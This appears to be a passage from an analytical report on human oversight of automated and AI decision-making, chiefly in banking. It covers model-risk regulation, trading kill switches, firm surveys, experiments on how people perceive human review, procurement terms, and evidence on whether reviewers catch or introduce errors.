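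The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' generative AI tools remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance. In July, the agencies were still planning to ask banks for information about their use of AI, according to the consultancy Charles River Associates (CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026)). Until the agencies give more guidance, each bank has to design its own approval process for the systems that its existing process fits least well.

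The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published five principles for managing model risk in SS1/23 in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce risk. They apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The PRA defines a model broadly enough to include one with qualitative output, so a language model can fall within the principles.

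| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | SS1/23 (UK, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Can fall within the definition of a model |
| Validation | Some independence from developers, with a review at least yearly | Generally before first use, with timing and depth that vary by model | Independent, with depth that varies by tier |
| Role of the board | Keeps model risk within the bank's tolerance | No specific task in the governance section | Sets the framework and the appetite for model risk |
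| Named individual | No named senior executive | People responsible for key activities | A senior manager responsible for the whole framework |

British banks seem content with broad principles. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that banks and insurers who met with the PRA in late 2025 broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. This is useful evidence of what firms will accept, but they have an interest in avoiding new rules.

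### Limits and kill switches in trading

Some systems make decisions too fast for anyone to review. Trading firms send thousands of orders a second, so they set limits in advance, which Baum and Laux would call anticipatory correction, and give staff a way to stop the system. Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lacked adequate limits and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

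The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in an order of October 2013. A technician installing new code on the eight servers that routed Knight's orders missed one of them. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, the switch activated Power Peg on the server the technician had missed. An earlier change had disabled the check that stopped the function when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

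People at Knight could have intervened. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading went wrong, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. That activated the old function there too and increased the losses.

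Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not linked that limit to any system that could block orders. It also lacked adequate written instructions for staff responding to such an incident. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that would exceed set financial limits. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply, and the SEC found Knight's certification inadequate.

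EU rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, specify human oversight in unusual detail. A firm must set limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm before the firm uses it.

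A limit that a person can dismiss is weaker than a hard block. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. He dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings without having to read them all. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled it. The FCA and the PRA fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in 2024, and the FCA criticised the bank for lacking a hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

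A lender could copy some of these controls. If its software normally refuses 40 per cent of applicants, the bank could suspend automatic refusals when the daily rate passes 50 per cent. That would catch a broken data feed before thousands of letters went out, but not a model that wrongly refuses a few women returning from parental leave each week, because their refusals would barely change the total. Limits work well in trading because the main danger is a large loss that shows up immediately in a number, whereas a wrongful loan refusal harms one person and may not appear in any figure the bank watches.

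### Accountability instead of a human in the loop

Banks have begun to report that human approval of each decision does not keep up with newer AI. Jakubowski reported in February 2026 (*BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*) that firms had told the Bank of England their validation methods and other controls were under strain as generative and agentic systems moved into core processes.

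In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, had questioned the value of a human in the loop. They suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. Their remarks did not change the rules.

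Making senior managers answerable to supervisors for outcomes has clear advantages. A senior manager can hire more reviewers or withdraw the model, which a loan officer with 300 files a day can't do. The bank also gains less by placing a junior employee in the process to take the blame. And a manager who is answerable for wrongful refusals has a reason to check how well the reviewers do their job.

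However, accountability works mainly after something has gone wrong. The threat of a fine may make the manager careful, but it can't reverse the refusal of an applicant on the day it happens. The manager also needs a way to discover errors, and the officers who read individual files may be the only people who see them. Overall accountability therefore depends on oversight further down, even if that oversight doesn't involve approving every decision.

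It also fits some risks poorly. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's review of the long-term impact of AI, predicts that risks will shift from harm within a single firm towards harm across the whole system as firms delegate more to AI. For example, in a simulation by the Wharton business school, trading programs that did not communicate with each other could still gradually come to manipulate prices by responding to one another's moves. The simulation is described in 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Financial Times report. In such a case, each firm's senior manager could have taken every reasonable step, and none would be responsible for the result.

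The FSB's own proposals keep human oversight. A few weeks after the remarks, it published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation on 12 practices for financial institutions. One of them is human oversight suited to a system's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. Others ask boards and senior managers to set the overall approach to AI, and institutions to define who is accountable throughout the organisation. The practices are not binding. The law firm Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes them as a distillation of what leading institutions already do, so they are better evidence of common practice than of which practices work.

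Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* quotes a description of the Bank of England's approach to its own systems as "a copilot, not an autopilot, there's a human somewhere in the loop". The word "somewhere" does not specify whether that person approves decisions, watches them or reads about them later.

### What firms have put into use

Of the 118 firms that responded to the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 75 per cent used AI. Some automated decision-making took place in 55 per cent of the uses they reported, but only 2 per cent of uses were fully autonomous. Firms rated 62 per cent of their uses as low in materiality and 16 per cent as high.

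The Bank of England and the FCA published a newer survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. The technology news site DIGIT gives the main figures in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of 196 firms, 86 per cent used AI. Of the 105 that answered detailed questions about AI agents, 80 per cent had put agents into use.

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
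|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within rules set in advance | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The 2 per cent figures for full autonomy in 2024 and 2026 measure different things. The first is a share of AI uses, while the second is a share of firms and represents about two of them. The regulators also warn that changes in who responded and what the survey covered limit direct comparisons.

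Firms are most cautious about decisions that directly affect money and customers. No more than 9 per cent used agents, or planned to within a year, for activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. These firms have long accepted other kinds of automated trading, so the restriction applies to choosing trades rather than executing them.

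This pattern is consistent with human control making AI easier for a bank to accept, but it doesn't prove it. Firms may be keeping people involved because the agents are unreliable, or because regulators or customers might object. The survey also omits proposals that risk committees turned down.

RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) describes discussions that the Bank of England held with firms in late 2025. It reports that cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods were slowing the introduction of AI, and that participants wanted supervisors to update their expectations on testing and outcomes. In these firms, a proposal evidently had to satisfy the validators as well as include a human reviewer. The account comes from firms that want to move faster, and it does not show how many of the delays were justified.

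The 2026 survey also found that 94 per cent of the 105 firms had a firm-wide policy, set of principles or standard on AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. A board therefore learns little by asking whether its bank has an AI policy, because the answer will nearly always be yes.

Bought-in systems make the directors' position harder. Suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems firms considered highly material, up from 35 per cent in 2024. According to 凤凰网, only 24 per cent of firms claimed a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. TSB's former chief information officer paid a fine for relying too readily on a supplier.

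### What directors and insurers ask

Many boards are not well placed to question such assurances. When the consultancy Deloitte surveyed nearly 700 directors and executives in 56 countries in early 2025, 66 per cent said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI, and 31 per cent said AI was not on the board's agenda. Both figures had fallen since its previous survey. Deloitte sells advice on the subject, and boards have probably learned more since then. Directors who don't understand a model can still ask for evidence they do understand, such as how many planted errors the reviewers caught, when someone last tested the stop function, and which executive can withdraw the system without anyone else's permission.

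Insurers that sell directors' and officers' insurance, which pays for claims like the one against Boeing's board, have reason to ask similar questions. American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that found a 978 per cent rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, and significant gaps in what standard policies cover. The rise is probably that large because there were very few such lawsuits in 2021, so it is a poor measure of how likely any one company is to face a claim.

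Insurers can examine how a company controls its AI, or refuse to cover AI at all. In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted what it called an "absolute" exclusion, which removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI. It was written for several kinds of liability policy, including directors' and officers' cover. Careful human oversight would not help a board with that exclusion in its policy, because the insurer would refuse a claim over a lending model however well people supervised it. Oversight could affect the price or availability of insurance only where the insurer is willing to cover AI and distinguishes good controls from bad ones.

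## How customers and affected people respond

Customers usually have to judge a bank's oversight from a sentence in a letter or a sales document, if they hear about it at all, while directors and insurers can ask for test results. Researchers have tested how people respond to such descriptions and to having some control over an algorithm themselves.

Experiments on people who use AI systems are weak evidence about how applicants respond to human oversight, because the two groups differ in how much control they have. Oversight lets a loan officer change the output of scoring software, but it does not give the loan applicant any control over the decision.

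### People who use the tool

People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it predicts better than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies in which participants had a financial incentive to forecast well and could use either their own forecasts or those of an algorithm built by experts. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if they could make only very limited changes. They also forecast more accurately as a result.

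*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found a similar effect on choice but the opposite effect on accuracy. In the study, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, predicted other people's maths test scores from short personal profiles. They could take a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were equally accurate on average, and matched the two so closely that either would have given a student almost the same number.

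Sele and Chugunova report that participants who had to accept the recommendation unchanged chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and that the share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could adjust it. Those who could adjust it were also more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to correct badly wrong recommendations than slightly wrong ones, and they tended to change the badly wrong ones by less.

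The experiments probably produced different results on accuracy because their participants had different alternatives to the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could use their own forecasts instead, which were usually worse, so anything that led them to use the algorithm tended to improve accuracy. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the alternative was an equally accurate person, so choosing the algorithm more often brought no gain in accuracy to offset participants' bad adjustments.

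The 7-point increase also measures only a shift between two sources of advice, and two-thirds of participants preferred the algorithm before they had any control over it. It doesn't show how many people who would refuse an algorithm outright would accept one with an override button.

*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) measured how much people value control compared with a better result. The study asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income through either a human expert or an algorithm. Each option promised a return of 3 or 21 per cent and either gave or denied the participant the final say. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Having the final say over the algorithm raised the average rating from 3.49 to 3.99. Increasing the algorithm's return raised it from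 2.57 to 4.97, almost five times as much.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 210 people and gave each a real £1 to invest. The promised return mattered about as much as before, but control no longer had a detectable effect. This suggests that people's choices may depend less on control than they say. The evidence is not strong, because the stake was only £1 and a sample that size could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the imaginary version.

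Control mattered much more in a third experiment, about an imaginary dating service. Giving people the final say over the algorithm's match raised the average from 2.66 to 4.36, while increasing the match's accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent raised it from 2.89 to 4.19. People may value control more when a choice is personal and there is no objective measure of whether it was right. A company that sells forecasting software to analysts should expect less benefit from an override button than one that sells software for personal choices.

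### People who are judged

Most experiments on affected people ask participants to read about a decision procedure and rate it. These participants are in a position closer to a loan applicant's than a loan officer's, but they don't face a real refusal.

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, showed each of 294 American online workers 30 short descriptions of public decisions made by software, ranging from which potholes to repair to which prisoners to parole. The researchers randomly varied several details, including the error rate (10 to 50 per cent) and what the organisation did about oversight. Participants used a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate", scored from −100 to 100. Another 305 people rated the same kinds of decision made by people.

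Participants gave software decisions an average legitimacy score of 8.9 if the organisation hired a professional to oversee them, −3.9 if it only told citizens that a computer was deciding, and −26.4 if it did neither. Decisions made by people without software scored −8.7, lower than those made by supervised software. Compared with only telling citizens, adding a professional raised scores by 19 points for parole and 17 for policing, but made no significant difference for potholes.

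The lowest score is partly due to the wording. Participants in that condition read that the organisation "does not notify citizens or provide oversight", which sounds like an admission of neglect. Real organisations rarely describe themselves that way, so comparing oversight with notice gives a better idea of what a bank might gain by mentioning its reviewers.

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, a 2022 study for a Max Planck institute in Germany, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach varied how much work a person did in a decision procedure. They showed each of 1,598 people in the US one version of the procedure, applied to police searches, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Participants rated its fairness and how accurate they expected it to be on scales from 1 to 7.

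| How the decision is made | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A person always does their own analysis as well as using the algorithm's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A person decides without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A person has the final say but usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm decides and nobody can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants rated full automation the least fair arrangement, but only 0.56 points below the best one. Its score was still above the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants did not consider it unfair.

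Expected accuracy explained much of the preference for combining a person's analysis with an algorithm's, but the dislike of full automation remained almost unchanged after the researchers controlled for expected accuracy. People seem to object to having no human in the process for reasons other than accuracy, so a bank that proves its software is accurate may still face some resistance. Participants' preferences were about the same whether they imagined facing the decision themselves or thought about the general public.

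*In Algorithms We Trust?* (Moritz, Witte and Gier-Reinartz, 2024) reports an online experiment on job applicants' views with 416 participants. They trusted an algorithm with a human in the loop more than either an algorithm or a human alone. Those who trusted the process more also found the employer more attractive. The researchers had expected "social presence", the feeling of dealing with another person, to explain the difference in trust, but it did not vary significantly between the three arrangements, so the reason for the extra trust remains unclear.

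*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which people considered AI more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them. Participants consistently rejected fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate.

### When a person makes no difference

In Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues' *Artificial fairness?* (2021), 642 people in the UK read about a police officer who relied either on experience or on a new algorithm. Participants trusted the algorithm less than experience for sending patrols to a crime hotspot, but trusted the two equally for stopping and searching someone in the street. The researchers found no overall difference in how fair participants considered the decisions.

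Having an officer give the order in every version of the story did not remove people's distrust of the algorithm in the hotspot case. Whether a decision succeeded or failed affected trust about one and a half times as much as whether it was based on experience or the algorithm. Hobson and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to accept an algorithm in stop and search because they know about human bias there.

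*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study that found no evidence that human oversight affected perceived fairness, although the ability to contest a decision did. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review several results that favour algorithms. Students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer than admissions by a committee. Public employees considered people fairer for complex tasks and algorithms for simple ones. In a policing experiment, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had too few Black officers.

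These results make sense if people compare an algorithm with the particular person who would otherwise decide. An applicant who expects prejudice from a loan officer has little reason to welcome the officer's discretion. A bank's promise of human review may attract customers who have had good experiences with its staff and worry those who have had bad ones, and an average across all customers would hide this difference.

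Applicants may also not recognise the oversight arrangements that researchers describe to them. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), commissioned by the UK's data protection regulator, reports on focus groups with 33 job seekers. Participants had a limited understanding of automation and often assumed that a decision was either human or fully automated. The regulator cites its commissioned research on public perceptions as part of the evidence that people see automated processes as potentially fairer than human ones. It also cites the focus groups as evidence of strong concern about fully automated hiring, and the same job seeker can hold both views.

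An organisation's reputation may matter more than its safeguards. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, included two conjoint experiments, which vary several features at once and use people's choices to estimate the weight of each. In total, 4,947 adults chose between schemes for sharing personal data. The organisations sharing and receiving the data accounted for more than 70 per cent of the influence on their choices, and safeguards for 15 per cent. Participants favoured schemes involving the National Health Service and tended to avoid those involving big technology companies.

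None of the safeguards was human review of a decision, and participants had to pick one of the two schemes even if they disliked both. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a distrusted company can win people over by adding a reviewer.

### What 91 per cent of people said

Surveys seem to show far more opposition to automation than the experiments do. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that 91 per cent of UK adults are concerned about computers making important decisions without human input, but that figure comes only from the DSIT survey's telephone interviews with 200 people who had very low digital engagement. To qualify, they had to agree with at least three of five statements, such as that they tend not to use email or find smartphones difficult, or say that they don't do those things.

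In the same interviews, 93 per cent saw a risk of companies selling data for profit, 92 per cent of hacking or theft, and 89 per cent of people having too little choice about data sharing. Nearly everyone agreed with nearly every item on the list, so it is hard to tell how much each risk mattered to them. DSIT asked its much larger online sample to choose the three greatest risks instead, so the two groups' answers are not comparable.

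Nobody asked the 200 people whether they would refuse a loan, a job or a benefit if software decided on it. People often use AI despite having concerns about it. In DSIT's *Public Engagement Survey 2025/2026* (2026; 30,698 respondents), 74 per cent were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, yet 59 per cent had used generative AI in the previous three months. At least three in ten adults were therefore both worried about AI's accuracy and using it. But people choose to use generative AI, whereas an applicant may have no say in whether software assesses her.

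Opposition looks smaller when the question is more specific. In *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)*, a late 2024 survey by the British social research organisation NatCen, 31 per cent of adults preferred humans to make and explain decisions, and the share rose with age. Many also wanted humans to remain accountable for decisions made using AI, particularly in justice and welfare.

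The kind of human involvement people want may also be changing. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from before and after generative AI became popular. In the later survey, far fewer people wanted AI to make decisions with a human able only to intervene, except in hiring, where the share rose from 17.67 to 20.12 per cent. Support for humans deciding with AI assistance changed less, but fell for several serious decisions, including medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners.

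These experiments predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hobson and colleagues collected their data in 2020, and Sele and Chugunova collected theirs in 2021. Waldman and Martin published their study before the release, as did Hermstrüwer and Langenbach. The participants therefore had much less experience of AI than a loan applicant has today. If the later survey is a good guide, a bank that relies on an officer monitoring a queue may now reassure fewer people than the experiments imply.

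### Reassurance without protection

In Waldman and Martin's study, a sentence about a professional overseeing the decision raised participants' ratings of legitimacy by 11.1 points compared with notice alone. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate lowered them by 10.8 points. Troublingly, the sentence roughly made up for the software being wrong in 30 per cent of cases instead of 20 per cent.

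The description left out what the professional did, and the stated error rate was no lower when one was present. Participants may reasonably have valued having someone accountable for the decision, or assumed that the professional would correct mistakes later. But an organisation could earn the same approval by hiring someone who neither answered for decisions nor corrected mistakes.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants knew more about the person's role, yet they gave almost the same fairness score to a person who usually relies on the algorithm as to a person deciding without one. The difference of 0.05 points was not statistically significant. A bank would probably disclose less in its letter to a customer. It could truthfully write that "a loan officer makes the final decision" even if the officer spent only 12 seconds on the file.

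Users can also be falsely reassured, like the participants in Sele and Chugunova's study who were more confident but less accurate. A bank officer who feels in control of the software may pass that confidence on to managers and applicants.

Weak oversight also appears to be common in recruitment, where the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found that many "decision support" tools were making the decisions in practice. It wants employers to assess their human involvement more thoroughly. By contrast, in a government survey that the ICO cites, 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. However, the survey covered many uses besides recruitment, and respondents could have counted a quick glance as a check.

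Customers are unlikely to correct weak human review by taking their business elsewhere, because an applicant sees one result and cannot compare it with what a careful reviewer would have decided. If two banks promise careful review and one spends far less on keeping that promise, that bank can offer better rates and win more customers.

Telling people more about the oversight, in plain words, could help a little. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated fairness 0.36 points higher when told that the person always did an independent analysis than when told that the person usually relied on the algorithm. But this effect depends on the description being true, which applicants have no way to check.

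### What buyers can put in a contract

Organisations that buy AI systems are better placed than applicants because they can demand evidence and set terms before they pay. They do this mainly through contract clauses, supplier questionnaires and certificates.

Public buyers in the EU can use voluntary model contract clauses for AI, which an EU network of public buyers updated in March 2025. The full version, for high-risk systems, turns many of the AI Act's requirements into contractual duties, including the oversight duty in Article 14. A lighter version covers other systems. Because the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk rules, a supplier that signs the full version owes these duties to its customer before it owes them to a regulator. The clauses leave matters such as payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer that does not add a penalty there may have little leverage when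 the oversight fails.

Clauses that repeat the Act also repeat its vagueness about what "effective" means. A questionnaire has the same weakness if it asks only whether the product has a human in the loop, because every supplier can answer yes. A lender buying scoring software would learn more by turning each promise into something it can check:

| The supplier's promise | A term the lender could check |
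|---|---|
| A human is always in the loop | The system cannot send a refusal until an officer has opened the file and entered a decision |
| Reviewers can override the system | Officers can change any result without a manager's permission, and the log records each change |
| Reviewers receive training | Officers take a test with planted errors before launch, and the supplier must improve the screen if they miss more than an agreed share |
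| The supplier monitors the system | The lender receives monthly figures on overrides and can inspect the logs |

The lender would still have to give its officers enough time. If a clause makes the supplier responsible for "effective human oversight" without dividing the tasks between supplier and lender, each can easily blame the other.

Certificates are quicker to check than contract terms but usually don't cover the same things. The best-known AI certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 that specifies how an organisation should manage AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside auditor can certify that a supplier meets the standard, which is useful evidence that somebody is responsible for these tasks. But the certificate doesn't show that a loan officer using the supplier's product will notice a wrong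 score.

Little public evidence shows that any of these tools changes what organisations buy. The ICO cites a 2025 survey by the technology company ANS in which 34 per cent of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier to adopting AI. Better assurances might therefore win over some hesitant buyers, but the figure doesn't separate oversight from other legal worries or show what the firms later bought. British financial firms rely heavily on their suppliers' own assurances about safety, which suggests that many sales go through without stronger proof.

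The design of a tender affects whether oversight can influence the outcome. A clause on oversight that every bidder must sign may improve the product, but it cannot help the buyer choose between bidders, whereas points for quality can. Suppose a council buying software for benefit claims gives up to 50 points for price and 5 for tested oversight. The cheapest bid gets all 50 price points, and the score falls in inverse proportion to the price. If the cheapest bidder scored zero for oversight, a supplier with full marks for it would lose its advantage by bidding about 11 per cent more. If good oversight raised the bid further, the supplier would lose the contract unless the council gave oversight more weight or excluded bidders whose reviewers failed the test.

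## Whether reviewers catch errors, and who is blamed

A test with planted errors can show a buyer how many mistakes the reviewers notice, but the buyer also needs to know how many correct results they overturn. A loan officer who overrules the software may approve a reliable applicant it had wrongly rejected, or reject one it had rightly approved. If the software is usually right, the officer has far more opportunities to introduce errors than to correct them.

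### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those errors that reviewers put right, and f the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn. As a share of all decisions, review removes e·h errors and adds (1 − e)·f. It reduces the total only if

e·h > (1 − e)·f

Suppose a bank's software makes 10,000 lending decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. Officers review every decision, catch half of the errors and wrongly overturn 3 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions. They fix 100 errors but create 294 new ones, so the bank ends up with 394 errors, almost twice as many as without review. Its board might not notice, because an override rate of 3.9 per cent looks healthy even though three-quarters of the overrides were mistakes.

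The same officers would be useful if the software were worse. At an error rate of 10 per cent, they would cut 1,000 errors to 770. The break-even error rate is f ÷ (f + h), or about 5.7 per cent here. If a bank upgraded its software and the error rate fell below that level, the same staff could follow the same procedure just as carefully and still add more errors than they corrected.

Now suppose a program flags 500 of the 10,000 decisions as doubtful, 150 of them really are wrong, and officers review only those 500. With the same h and f, they fix 75 errors, miss 75 and create about 11. Another 50 errors are in the unreviewed cases, so about 136 remain. The gain comes from the quality of the flags, since 30 per cent of the flagged decisions are wrong. If the bank chose 500 cases at random, only about 10 would be wrong, and review would raise the total number of errors slightly, to about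 210.

This count treats all errors as equally harmful. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions could be worthwhile if each error the officers fixed did at least three times as much harm as each one they created. That might be true of a disability benefit, where a wrongful refusal can leave someone without food and a wrongful payment costs the state a modest sum. But an organisation that relies on this argument still has to measure h and f.

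### What reviewers do with wrong advice

Some experiments contain enough detail to estimate these quantities. In a crossover study published in 2023, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with AI advice and once without, two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was 87.2 per cent without the AI and 96.4 per cent with it.

The study's counts imply that the AI was wrong in about 9.1 per cent of readings. Clinicians gave the right answer in 67 per cent of those cases, and a wrong answer in only 0.7 per cent of the cases where the AI was right. Adding a clinician therefore cut the error rate from 9.1 to 3.6 per cent.

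The same clinicians still showed automation bias. In 132 readings, someone who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong advice. These cases made up 45.5 per cent of the mistakes clinicians made with the AI's help. Before the test, the researchers had shown them examples of wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely completely on the AI. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards accepted that the AI had misled them. Rules such as Article 14 of the AI Act, which asks only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

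Other reviewers have done much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, published in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a real product.

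The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports similar results for physicians who received explanations with the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, the physicians were correct about a quarter of the time. When the advice was right, their accuracy was 92.8 per cent if the AI highlighted the relevant part of the image and 85.3 per cent if it showed similar images from earlier cases.

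Outside medicine, *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which 12 experienced teachers in Taiwan scored teaching videos with an AI's help. They were told to verify the AI's scores and not copy them. The researchers had secretly changed some of those scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to count. The teachers caught 44 per cent of the 26 errors and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the AI's correct scores.

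The table applies the formula to these results. Its last column gives the error rate above which review would reduce the total number of errors.

| Reviewers and task | Errors caught (h) | Correct outputs overturned (f) | Review helps if the error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, knee scans | 67% | 0.7% | 1% |
| Teachers, video scores | 44% | 10% | 19% |
| Physicians, AI advice with explanations | 24–26% | 7–15% | 23–36% |
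| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 20% | 20% | 51% |

These are rough estimates from tasks of very different difficulty. The teachers' figures count doubts about a score, whether or not the teacher acted on them. A radiologist who misread a mammogram despite a correct suggestion might have misread it without the suggestion too. But the estimates vary enough to rule out any general claim that human review does or doesn't work. The clinicians reading knee scans would improve almost any software they checked, whereas the inexperienced radiologists would improve only software that was wrong more than half the time.

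### Why good software is hard to supervise

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did alone and together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

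People working with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. That loss was slightly larger, 0.27, when the task was to choose between set options, as a loan officer does. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI alone was better than the person, while working together raised performance by 0.46 over the person alone when the person was better.

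Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show what may be happening. In both, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so combining the two was less accurate than using the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They were much better at judging when to overrule it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging whose answer to trust.

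The right comparison depends on the question. A hospital that wants better diagnoses from its doctors can reasonably compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't. That choice of comparison may partly explain why *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits. But someone who promises that a human will catch the software's mistakes is claiming that the software does better with the human than without, so the right comparison is with the software alone.

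Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled predate today's language models. AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023, so more reviewers now check systems that outperform them, the situation in which the pooled experiments found losses. The older results cannot show whether those losses are larger or smaller with newer systems.

Reviewers who trust software too little can do as much damage as those who trust it too much. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, August 2026 version), a study of professional radiologists, found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence from their own reading, although both partly reflected the same image. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance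 in Medical Imaging*, a 2023 experiment on head scans, reached the conclusion in its title. This can happen partly because, if software is right 98 per cent of the time, reviewers have 49 times as many chances to override a correct answer as to miss an error.

A more hopeful reading of the pooled experiments is that they gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported these experiments. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of the papers.

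When people received the AI's explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people received both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by an estimated 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments varied feedback alone, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. A bank would also find feedback hard to provide, because it has to wait years to see whether borrowers repay and can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

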